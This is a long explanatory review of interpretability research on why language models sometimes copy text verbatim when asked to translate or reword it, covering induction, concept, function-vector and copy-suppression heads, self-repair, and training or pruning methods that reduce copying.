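The model could still translate without the token heads, and could still copy text exactly without the concept heads. General damage can't explain this pattern, because each ablation left intact the tasks that the other impaired. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, because it can copy a familiar word by either route. The two routes therefore support the same answer when the user wants a copy, and can conflict only when the wording has to change.

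The separation was weaker for words that consist of a single token, where a token and a concept are nearly the same. It also varied between models. Llama-3-8b used both kinds of head to capitalize words. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also made the model worse at copying meaningless tokens. Pythia-6.9b fit the pattern worst, because removing its token heads also made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms. The team has no good explanation, but notes that Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others, and may not have fully separated the two routes.

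These tests score only the first token of one word, and the nine completed answers clearly show the model what to do. A user who pastes in a document and asks for a translation gives much less guidance.

### Paraphrasing a sentence instead of copying it

The team then tested whole sentences. They gave Llama-2-7b an ornate sentence about rereading one's comments on a poet's lines, and repeated it so that the model would write it out again. The intact model copied it exactly. With the top 32 token heads ablated, about 3 percent of all its heads, the model wrote a paraphrase that kept nearly all the meaning. It dropped "not without pleasure", changed "in many cases" to "many times", and moved "a kind of opalescent light" to the end.

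This result is the strongest evidence that verbatim copying competes with rewording inside a model. The prompt didn't ask for a paraphrase, and the researchers only removed components, so the model must already have been able to produce the reworded sentence. The token heads had made the exact copy more likely. The same competition could make a model copy text that a user wants reworded.

The experiment doesn't show that failure directly. An exact copy was the natural continuation of the prompt, so the token heads were helping the model do the intended task. All four models were small by current standards, and they were base models with no instruction tuning. The sentence results are individual examples, so they don't show how often ablation leads to a paraphrase.

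The other models' paraphrases were less accurate. OLMo-2-7b changed the meaning slightly with the phrase "not found them without pleasure". Pythia-6.9b added an unsupported claim that the comments were generally true. When the team removed only 16 of Pythia's heads and gave it more of the sentence to start from, it copied nearly everything and just moved a phrase.

The team also tried a short Python loop that collects every second item of a list. Llama-3-8b rewrote it as a single expression that does the same thing. The other three models did not produce equivalent code.

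On word lists with no answers filled in, the ablated Llama-2-7b stopped making a list and wrote sentences using the words. When the first nine answers were filled in, it could still copy the tenth English word. The completed answers may have kept it on the task, which would mean copying depends partly on how clearly the prompt shows what to do.

### Function vector heads and the choice of task

Concept heads can carry the meaning of "child" from a Spanish source, and function vector heads help determine whether the model writes it in Italian or Chinese. Researchers identify function vector heads by showing a model several examples of a task, such as pairs of antonyms, and inserting a head's output into a new prompt. If the model then produces antonyms, the head's output carries information about the task.

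Feucht and colleagues compared function vector heads and concept heads by patching their outputs between translation prompts that each had five worked examples. In one experiment, they took the outputs of 80 concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt and inserted them into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt with a different word to translate. Llama-2-7b then tended to translate the Spanish word into Chinese, so the patch changed the meaning of the output but not its language.

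Patching function vector heads had the opposite effect. When the team inserted their outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian prompt, the model kept the German word's meaning but wrote it in English. Removing function vector heads also reduced accuracy on translation and other tasks that can't be done by copying tokens. A model can therefore have the right meaning available and still fail because the signal for what to do with it is too weak.

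The evidence about output language is weaker than the evidence about meaning. Patching function vector heads from the Spanish-to-Italian prompt did not make the model write in Italian. Patching did switch the output to English, but these models favour English anyway, so part of the effect may have come from losing the signal for Russian rather than gaining one for English. The two kinds of head also overlap. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept copying score was also the strongest function vector head by a large margin.

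The signal about the task may have several parts. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) distinguishes heads that recognize the task from heads that learn how the examples map inputs to answers. In most of the models it tested, adding the output of task-recognition heads to a prompt without examples worked much better than adding the output of task-learning heads, but task-learning heads worked better for writing reviews.

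### Language heads and translation heads

In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) extended this approach from single words to whole sentences. They studied base models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families on 20 translation directions, from English into ten languages and back.

Each intact prompt contained five correct example translations and a new sentence. The researchers corrupted the examples in two ways. In one version, the translations were correct but in a mixture of languages, so the target language was unclear. The other version kept the target language but replaced each translation with an unrelated sentence, so the examples no longer showed that the meaning should stay the same. The researchers then patched in each head's average output from the intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct next token recovered. They used the mixed-language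 prompts to identify language heads and the unrelated-sentence prompts to identify translation heads.

Fewer than 1 percent of heads stood out, and they were largely the same ones in every direction. The two sets were mostly separate. When the team compared the top 5 percent of heads from each ranking in Gemma 3 12B, about 23 percent of each set also belonged to the other. This corresponds to a Jaccard index (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one) of 0.13. Two random sets of this size would have an expected index of about 0.03, so the overlap is small but larger than chance.

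The researchers also used the heads to make Gemma translate without an instruction. The prompt contained only a sentence marked as a question and a space for the answer. They averaged each head's output over many translation examples and added that average to Gemma's internal state as it wrote. Using about 1 percent of each set gave translations about as good as those from an ordinary request. Translations from English averaged 34.9 BLEU, compared with 37.5 when Gemma was given five example translations.

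Neither the translation heads nor the language heads were enough alone to make the model translate English into French. With only the translation heads' signal, the model kept the meaning of a sentence but sometimes wrote it in Chinese or Spanish. It wrote in French when given only the language heads' signal, but sometimes answered just "Vrai" ("True").

The added signals were averages over many examples, so they can't have carried the meaning of any particular sentence. The translation heads' signal must have caused the model to preserve the meaning of whatever source text it was given. This signal also worked when the team took it from a different pair of languages. In these experiments, both sets of heads specified parts of the task, and other components must have supplied the content. Concept heads, unlike the translation heads, carry the content itself.

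### Source wording returns when language heads are removed

Lasnier and colleagues next set the outputs of some heads in Gemma 3 12B to zero and explicitly asked it to translate. With 1 percent of the language heads removed, the model could no longer keep to the target language when translating from English. It switched languages within sentences, and translation quality collapsed. Removing random heads did much less damage. When translating into English, the model still wrote English without its language heads, but the translations got worse. The team concludes that English is the default and that the language heads have to override it.

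Two of the team's four English-to-French examples also contain long stretches of copied source text. In one, the source describes a man called Aristarchus. The output begins in French, keeps the English spelling of his name, and then copies "said that the Solar System moved around the Sun" from the source. The other output begins in French, uses a Spanish phrase for carbon dioxide, and then copies the last 16 words of the English sentence.

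The Aristarchus example fits the account of how induction heads continue a copy. The name is the same in the output and the source, so induction heads can match it and copy the next source token, "said". If the language heads had been working, the French continuation would have had more support. But the researchers did not check whether induction heads produced the English ending, and ordinary continuation from an English name could have contributed.

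In a third example, the model switched to English but wrote sentences about the scientific method that did not repeat the source's wording. In the fourth, it stayed in French. The team chose these examples as illustrations and did not report how much of the output was copied overall.

The results for translation heads are harder to interpret. Lasnier and colleagues report that removing these heads led to poor translations and a lot of repetition of the source. But they also say the model consistently wrote French, and all four published examples are in French. The repetition might be rare, or it might occur mainly in other language pairs. If it is common, losing the signal to preserve meaning can lead to copying even when the language heads still work.

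### The weak-task-signal hypothesis

These experiments suggest that some copying failures happen when the signal for the task is weak and the token heads remain strong. In translation, the task signal includes the output of the language heads. In summarization, it would have to favour shorter or different wording.

The earlier example of "house" and "maison" left out the concept heads. They carry a meaning that either word can express, so suppose they add the same amount m to both logits. Let t be the amount that token heads add to "house", and g the amount that the task signal adds to "maison". The two logits are

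"house": t + m

"maison": g + m

Since only the difference between them matters, m cancels out:

P("house") = 1 / (1 + e^(g − t))

A model could therefore carry the meaning of "house" perfectly well and still copy the English word. (A real model's concept heads might favour English to some degree.)

Only measurements inside the model could show whether it copied a sentence because the task signal was weak or because the token signal was unusually strong.

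The hypothesis also predicts different results from two repairs. Strengthening the task signal should produce French. Removing the token heads should stop the exact copying but may not produce French, because "home" and other English words can also express the meaning. If the task signal is weak, the model might paraphrase the input in English. Counting copied words would not detect this failed translation.

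Some earlier results fit the hypothesis. Sun and Miceli-Barone found that Llama 2 repeated English questions when asked to translate them, but translated them well when given one example translation. An example makes the task clearer, which may strengthen the output of function vector heads. A weak task signal could also explain why Llama3-8B failed to switch to the right language in its last layers, though that experiment involved conversation rather than translation.

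A weak task signal explains other copying failures less well. A translation system trained on pairs whose target text was left untranslated has learned that a copy is sometimes the right output, so it can copy even when the task signal is strong. Redaction requires copying most of the text and changing only certain words. A general signal to redact would not identify those words, so a name could leak because the model failed to recognize it as something to redact.

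### Evidence from instruction-tuned models

None of the studies described here tested the hypothesis directly by removing token heads from an instruction-tuned model that was copying text it should have transformed. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) came closest, studying four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each before and after instruction tuning.

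The team first gave the models a list of 1,000 tokens twice. A head's induction score is the average share of its attention during the second run that goes to the token that followed the current one in the first. The team then presented 500 random words, repeated one from the middle, and measured the probability the models gave to the word that had followed it. They averaged the results over 5,000 random orders to cancel out links between particular words. The table shows the average induction scores and how this probability changed as the team removed heads from the tuned models, starting with the highest-scoring one.

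| Model | Induction score before tuning | Induction score after tuning | Probability with 1 head removed | Probability with 100 heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.54 | 0.50 | 4.300% | 1.424% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.354% | 0.157% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.065% | 0.060% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.417% | 0.018% |

Instruction tuning hardly changed the average scores, so these models' heads attended to the token they would copy about as much as before. The copying probabilities are low because one repeated word is weak evidence that the whole list is about to repeat. Removing induction heads still reduced these probabilities substantially in every tuned model except Llama, which copied little to begin with. Removing 100 random heads usually raised them, which may mean that some other heads normally suppress copying.

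In a second test, Llama and Qwen had to reproduce a list of 14 letters after seeing other lists and their copies. Removing induction heads harmed their performance more than removing random heads. This confirms that induction heads help tuned models copy exactly. But copying was the correct response here, so the test doesn't show whether the same heads cause unwanted copying.

The internal signal that Eisenstadt and colleagues used to recognize copying offers more indirect evidence. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the signal was clearest in the middle layers, and clearer just after the attention heads than after the feed-forward layers. It also predicted how far a copy would continue. When the signal was present, 30 percent of proposed copies matched the model's own output for the full 20 tokens the team allowed, compared with 4.7 percent when it was absent. The team did not change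 the signal, so it could be a result of copying heads being active rather than their trigger.

Fine-tuning on translations may also leave the relevant heads in place. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, found that fewer than 5 percent of Llama-2-7b's heads mattered when it translated single words. Some of these heads attended mainly to the source word and others to cues about the task, such as the name of a language. Fine-tuning on translation data hardly changed which heads mattered, but further training on a billion tokens of ordinary multilingual text changed this considerably. This makes it more plausible that findings from base models carry over to tuned ones, but the evidence is from only one model and one kind of fine-tuning.

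Researchers could test this hypothesis directly on documents that a tuned model returns untranslated. They could remove the token heads, remove the same number of random heads, and separately add the average output of the language heads. If the hypothesis is right, removing token heads should reduce exact copying more than removing random ones, and adding the language heads' output should turn copies into translations. The test should also include names and figures that ought to stay the same, to check whether either change damages legitimate copying. Researchers could also compare models trained with copying held back, as in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025).

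### Feed-forward layers can matter as much as heads

An attention head can contribute to copying without accounting for most of it. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) removed the top induction head from each of eight small models and measured how well they completed a repeated sequence. In three of the models, this clearly hurt performance more than removing random heads did. In the GPT-2 models, the effect was weak or not statistically significant.

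Removing the feed-forward block in the same layer lowered the score about as much as removing the head, or more. In Pythia-70m, the score fell by 2.16 without the block, compared with 1.41 without the head. But a feed-forward block is much larger than one attention head and helps process almost any text, so removing it may have harmed the model's predictions in general rather than copying in particular. The models were also tiny, and the relative effects could differ in larger ones.

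Zhang, Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the larger Llama-2-7b. They counted a head as important if patching it changed the logit of the correct translation by more than 1 percent. Patching the last layer's feed-forward block changed that logit by 70 percent. They think attention heads bring in the source word and the task cue, and later feed-forward layers turn these into a word in the target language.

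The task signal could therefore weaken after the attention heads. The language heads might correctly indicate French, but the later layers might fail to produce a French word. Adding more of the language heads' output could still help by giving those layers a stronger input. If it did not, the fault might be in the feed-forward layers, where Nie and colleagues found neurons whose removal made Llama3-8B answer in the right language more often.

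## Attention heads that suppress copying

When Bajaj and colleagues removed random attention heads from instruction-tuned models, the models usually became more likely to copy, so some heads may work against copying. The best-documented example is head 7 of layer 10 (L10H7) in GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that this head mainly lowers the scores of words the model is about to repeat. Copying failures might occur because such heads are too weak.

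### How L10H7 works

Suppose GPT-2 has read "All's fair in love and" and has to predict the next word, "war".

1. Earlier layers predict "love", a word that already stands in the sentence.
2. At "and", L10H7's query matches the token that the model currently predicts, so the head attends back to "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which lets "war" win.

If "love" had a logit of 5 and "war" 4.5, "love" would have a 62 percent chance against "war". Lowering its logit by 1 would cut that to 38 percent. (These numbers are illustrative.)

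L10H7 attends to an earlier copy of the predicted token and lowers that token's probability, whereas a token induction head starts from the current token. In a sentence from the web about Adobe users who picked easy-to-guess passwords, L10H7 lowered the probability of a second "Adobe" where "passwords" was correct. It also makes related forms less likely, such as "prison" after "prisons", but has less effect on words like "of" and "the", which recur in almost any text.

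### How much of the head's behaviour this explains

McDougall and colleagues first used the head's weights to calculate how it would change every logit if it attended only to a given token, repeating this for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. For 84.7 percent of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell furthest. This percentage counts each vocabulary token once, however often it appears in text. On web text, when the head gave a token more than 10 percent of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.2 percent of cases.

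They also calculated which token the head would attend to most if the model predicted a particular token and the head could attend to any token in the vocabulary. For 95.7 percent of tokens, it was the predicted token itself.

The third test was an ablation that kept only copy suppression. At each position, the team kept the head's output from the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted would come next. From that output, they kept only the part that lowered the token's own logit. They compared this with switching off the head's direct effect entirely:

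share explained = 1 − (change in predictions with only copy suppression / change with the head off)

The team measured each change by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. For example, if switching the head off changed the predictions by 0.1 on average, and keeping only copy suppression changed them by 0.0231, copy suppression would account for 76.9 percent of the head's effect. The team found the same share on web text, and a share of 88.1 percent in the 1 percent of cases where the head mattered most.

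The share of L10H7's effect that copy suppression explains depends on the measure. When the team measured how far each prediction's error moved in either direction, copy suppression explained only 45 percent. The same ablation also preserved more than half the effect of many other heads, although L10H7 had the highest share. When the team computed the head's attention from the predicted tokens alone, the explained share fell to 25 percent, or 61 percent after some adjustments. Something else in the model's internal state must therefore help determine when L10H7 acts, but the team could not identify it.

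### Self-repair

Heads like L10H7 also complicate ablation experiments. When researchers switch off one part of a network, later parts often change their output and make up for some of the loss, an effect called self-repair.

McDougall and colleagues studied copy suppression in sentences that mention John and Mary and then stop after a phrase such as "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", where the next word should be "John". Three heads copy "John" forward. L10H7 and a head in the last layer, L11H10, then lower the probability of "John", though not by enough to change the answer. Earlier researchers had noticed that these two heads work against the correct name and called them negative heads. Copy suppression explains this behaviour. The heads make "John" less likely because the model already predicts it.

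When the team switched off the three copying heads, the negative heads had less to suppress, so they lowered "John" by less. For every later component c, the team calculated its share of the repair:

share(c) = (contribution after − contribution before) / (sum of these changes over all later components)

A component's contribution is the amount it adds to the gap between the logits of "John" and "Mary". Weaker suppression by the two negative heads accounted for 39 percent of what later components restored to this gap. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which copy names themselves when the usual copying heads are off. The 39 percent is a share of the compensation in one type of sentence, so it doesn't show how much of the lost performance the model recovered.

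Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair on ordinary text in models of several families and sizes. The repair was incomplete, varied widely between prompts, and sometimes overcorrected. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, switched off ten heads that retrieve the correct name in the larger GPT-2 XL, and the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of those logits, or 33 percent, which is close to McDougall's figure.

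Measuring a copying head's contribution by switching it off can give too low an estimate, because the suppression that opposed the head weakens at the same time. The experiments that removed induction heads may have underestimated those heads' contribution for the same reason.

### Do these heads favour the truth?

GPT-2 tends to repeat a false statement from its prompt. Given "The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is", it usually answers "Indonesian". Ortu and colleagues found that strengthening a few attention heads, including L10H7, made the true answer more common, and described them as heads for recalling facts. McDougall and colleagues' account implies that these heads suppress copying whether the copied word is true or false.

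In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment and then separated the two explanations. They first multiplied the attention from L10H7 and L11H10 to the false answer. GPT-2 gave the true answer on 412 of 10,000 prompts without the change, on 5,032 when the attention was multiplied by five, and on 5,274 when it was multiplied by ten. Changing random heads by similar amounts made little difference.

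The next experiment put the true answer in the prompt, so that copying it would be correct. True answers became less common as the attention rose, so the heads don't seem to suppress only falsehoods. With ten times the attention, both GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, a base model with 6.9 billion parameters, gave the true answer less than 70 percent of the time. Pythia's other answers were mostly "the" or "also", which suggests that suppressing a copied word doesn't by itself supply a good replacement.

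Many of the original true answers may also have been copies, because the subject's name contained the true answer in 62 percent of GPT-2's prompts. With ten times the attention, GPT-2 gave the true answer 71 percent of the time on those prompts and 23 percent of the time on the others.

Results on random text support the same conclusion. Olsson and colleagues described anti-induction heads, which lower the token that an induction head would raise. McDougall and colleagues found that heads with high anti-induction scores on repeated random tokens also tended to suppress the copied name in the "John" and "Mary" sentences. L10H7 ranked first in GPT-2 Small on both measures. Random tokens are neither true nor false, and these heads lower the copied token even though it correctly continues the repeated sequence.

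The evidence therefore suggests that the heads suppress copying in general, at least in GPT-2. In Pythia-6.9B, the heads were more specialized. Campregher and colleagues found one that promoted the copied answer when the answer was a place and the true answer when it was a language.

### Copying develops before suppression

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed both abilities through the training of three Pythia models. The models read sentences that mentioned Mary and John, then broke off after a phrase such as "John gave a drink to". The researchers checked whether the correct name, "Mary", had a higher logit than the repeated name, "John". Guessing would be right half the time. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model was right only 32 percent of the time, although it was still getting better at predicting text in general.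 All nine other training runs the researchers checked at this size also fell below chance.

At this low point, a set of heads was already copying the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin replaced those heads' output with their average output on sentences without a repeated name, and the correct name became more likely in all three models. When they instead changed the name that the heads read at the first mention of "John", the heads' contribution shifted to the new name, so the heads were copying the name they read.

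The researchers then picked the head whose removal from the finished model most weakened the preference for the correct name. In each finished model, this head attended to the repeated name and lowered that name's logit, but at the low point the head did almost nothing. They then put the head's finished weights into the model from the low point.

| | 160 million parameters | 410 million | 1 billion |
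|---|---|---|---|
| Head's attention to the repeated name, low point | 0.9% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| The same, end of training | 93.4% | 33.6% | 52.7% |
| Correct name's logit minus repeated name's, low point | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
| The same, after the transplant | +0.85 | +1.88 | +0.98 |
| Share of the full improvement recovered | 35.3% | 67.9% | 40.5% |

The transplant alone reversed the average preference in every model. Other components matter too, since the finished 160-million-parameter model was still right 78 percent of the time without this head.

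The two abilities develop a short time apart. In the smallest model, the head's attention to the repeated name rose from 0.9 to 85 percent over the next 1,000 steps. This fits the earlier finding by Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, that copying and suppressing heads appear over roughly the same period in Pythia models.

The suppressing head helps here, whereas L10H7 opposes the correct name in the same kind of sentence. Tigges and colleagues explain that in Pythia, both names already have high scores before the suppressing heads act, and these heads lower the score of the more repeated name. But Gupta and colleagues found that Pythia's suppressing heads mainly lower the correct name's score. Gupta's team selected heads partly by their weights, while Dahiya and Blondin selected a head by its benefit to the task, so the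 two teams may have studied different heads.

Copying develops before suppression in these models, but the reason is unknown. Dahiya and Blondin suggest that suppression may become useful only once there is a copied prediction to suppress, or that the training data may determine the order.

A larger model shows a similar sequence on another task. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt in which made-up words take an ending for each property, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. The nearest example gives "zud-or-um" for one big "zud", and the model has to produce the form for many big "wugs". The correct answer is "wug-or-nak", but copying the nearest example's endings gives "wug-or-um". OLMo-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model, at first depended more on the nearest example than on the requested property. This reversed between 336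 and 630 billion training tokens, but the model didn't reliably write the correct form until about 3.6 trillion.

Copying is not clearly simpler than suppressing copying. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained small one-layer networks to sort numbers. When the numbers were close together, one head learned to copy them and the other eventually learned to suppress copying. Although suppression formed last, the finished network scored as less complex than one whose two heads each copied a different range of numbers.

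In the same sorting network, removing the suppressing head made the predictions less confident. This casts doubt on McDougall and colleagues' suggestion that such heads may exist to restrain overconfident predictions, although L10H7 does reduce GPT-2's overconfidence. Urdshals and Urdshals propose that suppressing heads adjust confidence in either direction, depending on how accurate the copying is.

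### Do models copy because suppression is too weak?

The weak-suppression conjecture says that a model copies text it should transform because heads like L10H7 don't lower the copied words enough. In the earlier translation example, copying added t to the logit of "house" and the task signal added g to the logit of "maison". If suppression subtracts s from "house", then

P("house") = 1 / (1 + e^(g + s − t))

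With t = 5, g = 4 and s = 2, the model copies "house" 27 percent of the time. If s falls to 0.5, it copies the word 62 percent of the time. A drop of 1.5 in the task signal would have the same effect.

No published experiment appears to have measured copy suppression in an instruction-tuned model while it translated, summarized or redacted a text. The link between weak suppression and copying failures is therefore conjecture, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

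L10H7 responds to confident predictions of words already in the context, and nobody has shown that it responds to instructions. If it responds only to those predictions, it would lower the score of "house" by the same amount whether the user wanted a translation or an exact copy. The unidentified part of its input might carry information about the task, but McDougall and colleagues don't explain precisely when or how strongly the head acts. Strengthening this suppression would also be a poor way to fix redaction failures, because it would suppress the harmless words the model should copy as well as the names it should remove.

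Suppression also gets weaker in larger models without obviously causing a problem. Gupta and colleagues found that the suppressing heads reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one by about 25 percent of the final lead in Pythia-410M and 5 percent in Pythia-12B. The larger model may have less to correct. In the four smaller models, the lead peaked before the last layer and then shrank, whereas in the two largest it was greatest at the end. All six were base models, and completing a sentence with a name is much easier than translating a sentence.

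Weakening the copy may not produce the right answer either. Yang and colleagues trained a 360-million-parameter model with a penalty on ten heads that favoured copying in the word-ending task. The heads' attention to the copied ending fell almost to zero, but the model never wrote the correct form, because it had not learned to build it. Weakening the copy is more likely to help a model that translates well most of the time, since it can already produce the correct answer.

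The closest evidence from instruction-tuned models comes from questions containing "not". Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered a question correctly without the "not", it repeated that answer 37 to 71 percent of the time after the "not" was added. The rate was 52 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.

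In Gemma 3 12B, the team found heads that retrieve the original answer and become less active after "not". One head's attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36 to 9 percent when the model changed its answer, but only from 38 to 17 percent when the model repeated the original. Suppression still occurred in the failures but was weaker, as expected from the conjecture.

Strengthening the suppression did little, however. When the team removed what the selected heads took from those words, the model still repeated its answer in 95 percent of the failed cases. Doubling the response of neurons that promote an alternative, such as "Paris", reduced the repetition rate to 59 percent. The lack of a strong alternative seems to have mattered more than the weak suppression. This mechanism also differs from L10H7's. "Madrid" came from the model's memory, not from the prompt, and the heads retrieved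 it less instead of lowering a copied word's score.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that layers partly cancel the output of the layer just before them in five of seven model families, including instruction-tuned versions. This is probably not the same as copy suppression, because it happens on nearly all tokens, not just copied ones, and doesn't happen in GPT-2.

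Instructions that forbid a word may be a better place to look for copy suppression. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B not to mention certain concepts and examined the cases in which it complied. Some heads in the middle layers attended more to the words when they were forbidden than when they were only mentioned. Attention alone doesn't show whether these heads suppress the words, because L10H7 attends to the word it suppresses and a copying head attends to the word it copies. The researchers did not measure whether the heads raised or lowered the forbidden words' logits. Taking that measurement on names that a model should redact would show whether an instruction can activate copy suppression, and whether the suppression is weaker when a name leaks.

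## Models trained or edited to copy less

A model that copies less should do better at tasks whose answers are not in the prompt if copying competes with rewording, and worse if those tasks depend on copying. Several teams have tested this by changing how a model is trained or by editing a model after training. Most of their models have fewer than 3 billion parameters.

### Training that ignores predictable repeats

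A model in training normally learns from its error on every token. HAPAX, a training method that *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* introduced in November 2025, ignores the error on tokens that induction could have predicted. A token is left out if it and the token before it have already occurred as a pair in the same stretch of text. Suppose a text reads "The council voted. The council met." The second "council" doesn't count, because "The council" has occurred before. "Met" does count, because "voted" followed "council" the first time. If U tokens remain, and p is the probability the model gave each correct one, then

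loss = −(1/U) × (sum of log p over the U remaining tokens)

The model still reads the tokens that don't count. They made up 31.7 percent of the 41.7 billion tokens in the training text of a 1-billion-parameter model.

The team tested copying by showing each model 25 random tokens, repeating the first 24, and checking whether it predicted the 25th. After 5,000 training steps, an ordinary model was right 93.7 percent of the time and the HAPAX model 13.3 percent. A model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, scored 93.5 percent, so training on fewer tokens can't explain the drop. When training ended after 19,900 steps, the HAPAX model's accuracy was still 66 percent below the ordinary model's. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 attention heads at some point gave over 80 percent of their attention to the token that induction would copy, compared with one head in the HAPAX model.

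The team then tried 34 tasks whose answers are not in the question, with five solved examples in each prompt. They repeated the comparison with 2.8-billion-parameter models. The table shows average accuracy.

| Tasks | Ordinary, 1B | HAPAX, 1B | Ordinary, 2.8B | HAPAX, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tenses, plurals, synonyms, antonyms | 30.3% | 39.8% | 36.1% | 41.8% |
| Translating single words into English | 4.3% | 6.1% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
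| Factual knowledge | 18.1% | 18.8% | 21.4% | 24.9% |
| Capitals, letters and word length | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.1% | 30.0% |
| Classifying texts and answering questions | 39.2% | 9.4% | 41.2% | 23.2% |
| All 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% | 23.0% | 25.2% |

Performance held up on most tasks that require new output, and improved on some. The exception was the group that included classifying news stories and judging sentiment. In these tasks, the correct label often appeared in the solved examples, so a model could score well by reusing labels. When the team used only examples whose answers differed from the correct one, the smaller ordinary model's score on this group fell from 39.2 to 4.7 percent, while the HAPAX model's rose from 9.4 to 18.1 percent.

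That rise may not reflect a better grasp of the task. HAPAX counts errors only where the correct token did not follow the same word earlier, so it rewards a model for avoiding earlier continuations. If a task has two labels and every example carries the wrong one, a model that avoids repetition will tend to choose the right one. The HAPAX models' lead across all 34 tasks under this stricter test, 22.1 to 15.1 percent at 1 billion parameters, therefore probably overstates their advantage. The results for word forms and translation are more reliable, because removing shared answers hardly changed them.

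Evidence from the attention heads also suggests that HAPAX models avoid repetition. Of the ten heads that attended most to the token that induction would copy, six lowered that token's probability, compared with two in the ordinary model. Concept induction heads and function vector heads still developed. This fits the work of Feucht and colleagues, who showed that copying tokens is separate from carrying meaning. When they removed token induction heads, the model paraphrased text instead of copying it.

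The team had first tried to suppress the heads directly by penalising the induction attention pattern. The model learned to copy anyway by reading the same information from a neighbouring position. In a 160-million-parameter model, resetting the strongest induction heads whenever they formed produced about three times as many induction heads as usual. Training text full of repetition rewards copying by any available route, so switching off one set of heads during training may not remove the behaviour.

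### Extra practice at copying

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, ran the opposite experiment on models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. They added snippets to the training text, each consisting of 20 random tokens repeated once. At first, snippets preceded about half of the ordinary passages, and this share fell steadily to zero. In the two smaller models, induction heads appeared in earlier layers than usual.

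The extra training on snippets brought no consistent benefit. Scores on 14 standard benchmarks hardly changed. On 19 simple tasks, such as capitalizing a word or choosing one from a list, the ordinary 1-billion-parameter model outscored the versions trained on snippets.

Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2 percent of induction heads in each layer. The ordinary 1-billion-parameter model's score on the simple tasks fell by 19.5 percent, compared with 4.0 percent when they removed random heads. A finished model can depend on heads that it could have learned to do without, so this result may be compatible with HAPAX, whose models did well with few induction heads. Several of the simple tasks also require the model to copy a word from a list, so removing copying heads should lower scores on them.

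### Neurons that favour answers from the examples

Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning Through Neuron Pruning*, edited already trained models instead. They studied copying bias, in which a model gives a wrong answer that matches one from the worked examples. In a vowel-counting task, the prompt might show that "New York" has 2 vowels and "Lyon" has 1, then ask about "Florida". The correct answer is 3, so 1 or 2 would be a copying error, while 4 would be an ordinary mistake.

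They collected prompts on which a model made copying errors and scored individual neurons with a method called integrated gradients. Let G be the size of the gap between the probability of the examples' answers and the probability of the correct answer. If a neuron's normal value is a, the method raises it from 0 to a in 20 equal steps and measures the slope of G at each step:

score = (a/20) × (sum of the 20 slopes)

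This score approximates how much G changes when the neuron goes from off to its normal value. If G is 0.1 with the neuron off and 0.3 with it on, the score is about 0.2. The team rescaled the scores for each prompt, averaged them, and set the weights of the highest-scoring neurons to zero. They removed 1 to 10 percent of the neurons in one layer of each model, and chose the layer and percentage using further vowel-counting problems.

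The edited models were then tested on 18 other tasks, including changing case, forming plurals and naming capitals, with no further adjustment. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-2 Small's accuracy at turning a letter into upper case rose from 24 to 53 percent after the edit. On the same task, the accuracy of OPT-350M, another small transformer, rose from 24 to 51 percent, while removing the same number of neurons at random left it at 23 percent.

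The gains were smaller when the prompt made the task clearer. Averaged over the 18 tasks, the accuracy of OPT-125M, a smaller model from the same family as OPT-350M, rose from 15 to 23 percent with one example in the prompt but only from 26 to 29 percent with four. A few scores fell slightly. For instance, GPT-2 Medium's accuracy at giving the last item of a list fell from 66 to 62 percent with one example.

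In each model, therefore, one set of neurons found on a single task affected many others. This is what we would expect from a shared cause, at least for answers copied from examples. The neurons don't seem necessary for copying in general, because GPT-2 Small improved from 42 to 62 percent after the edit at giving the last item of a list, which requires copying it from the question. The fault is more like the repeated "EU" answers in the conversation experiments than like an untranslated document.

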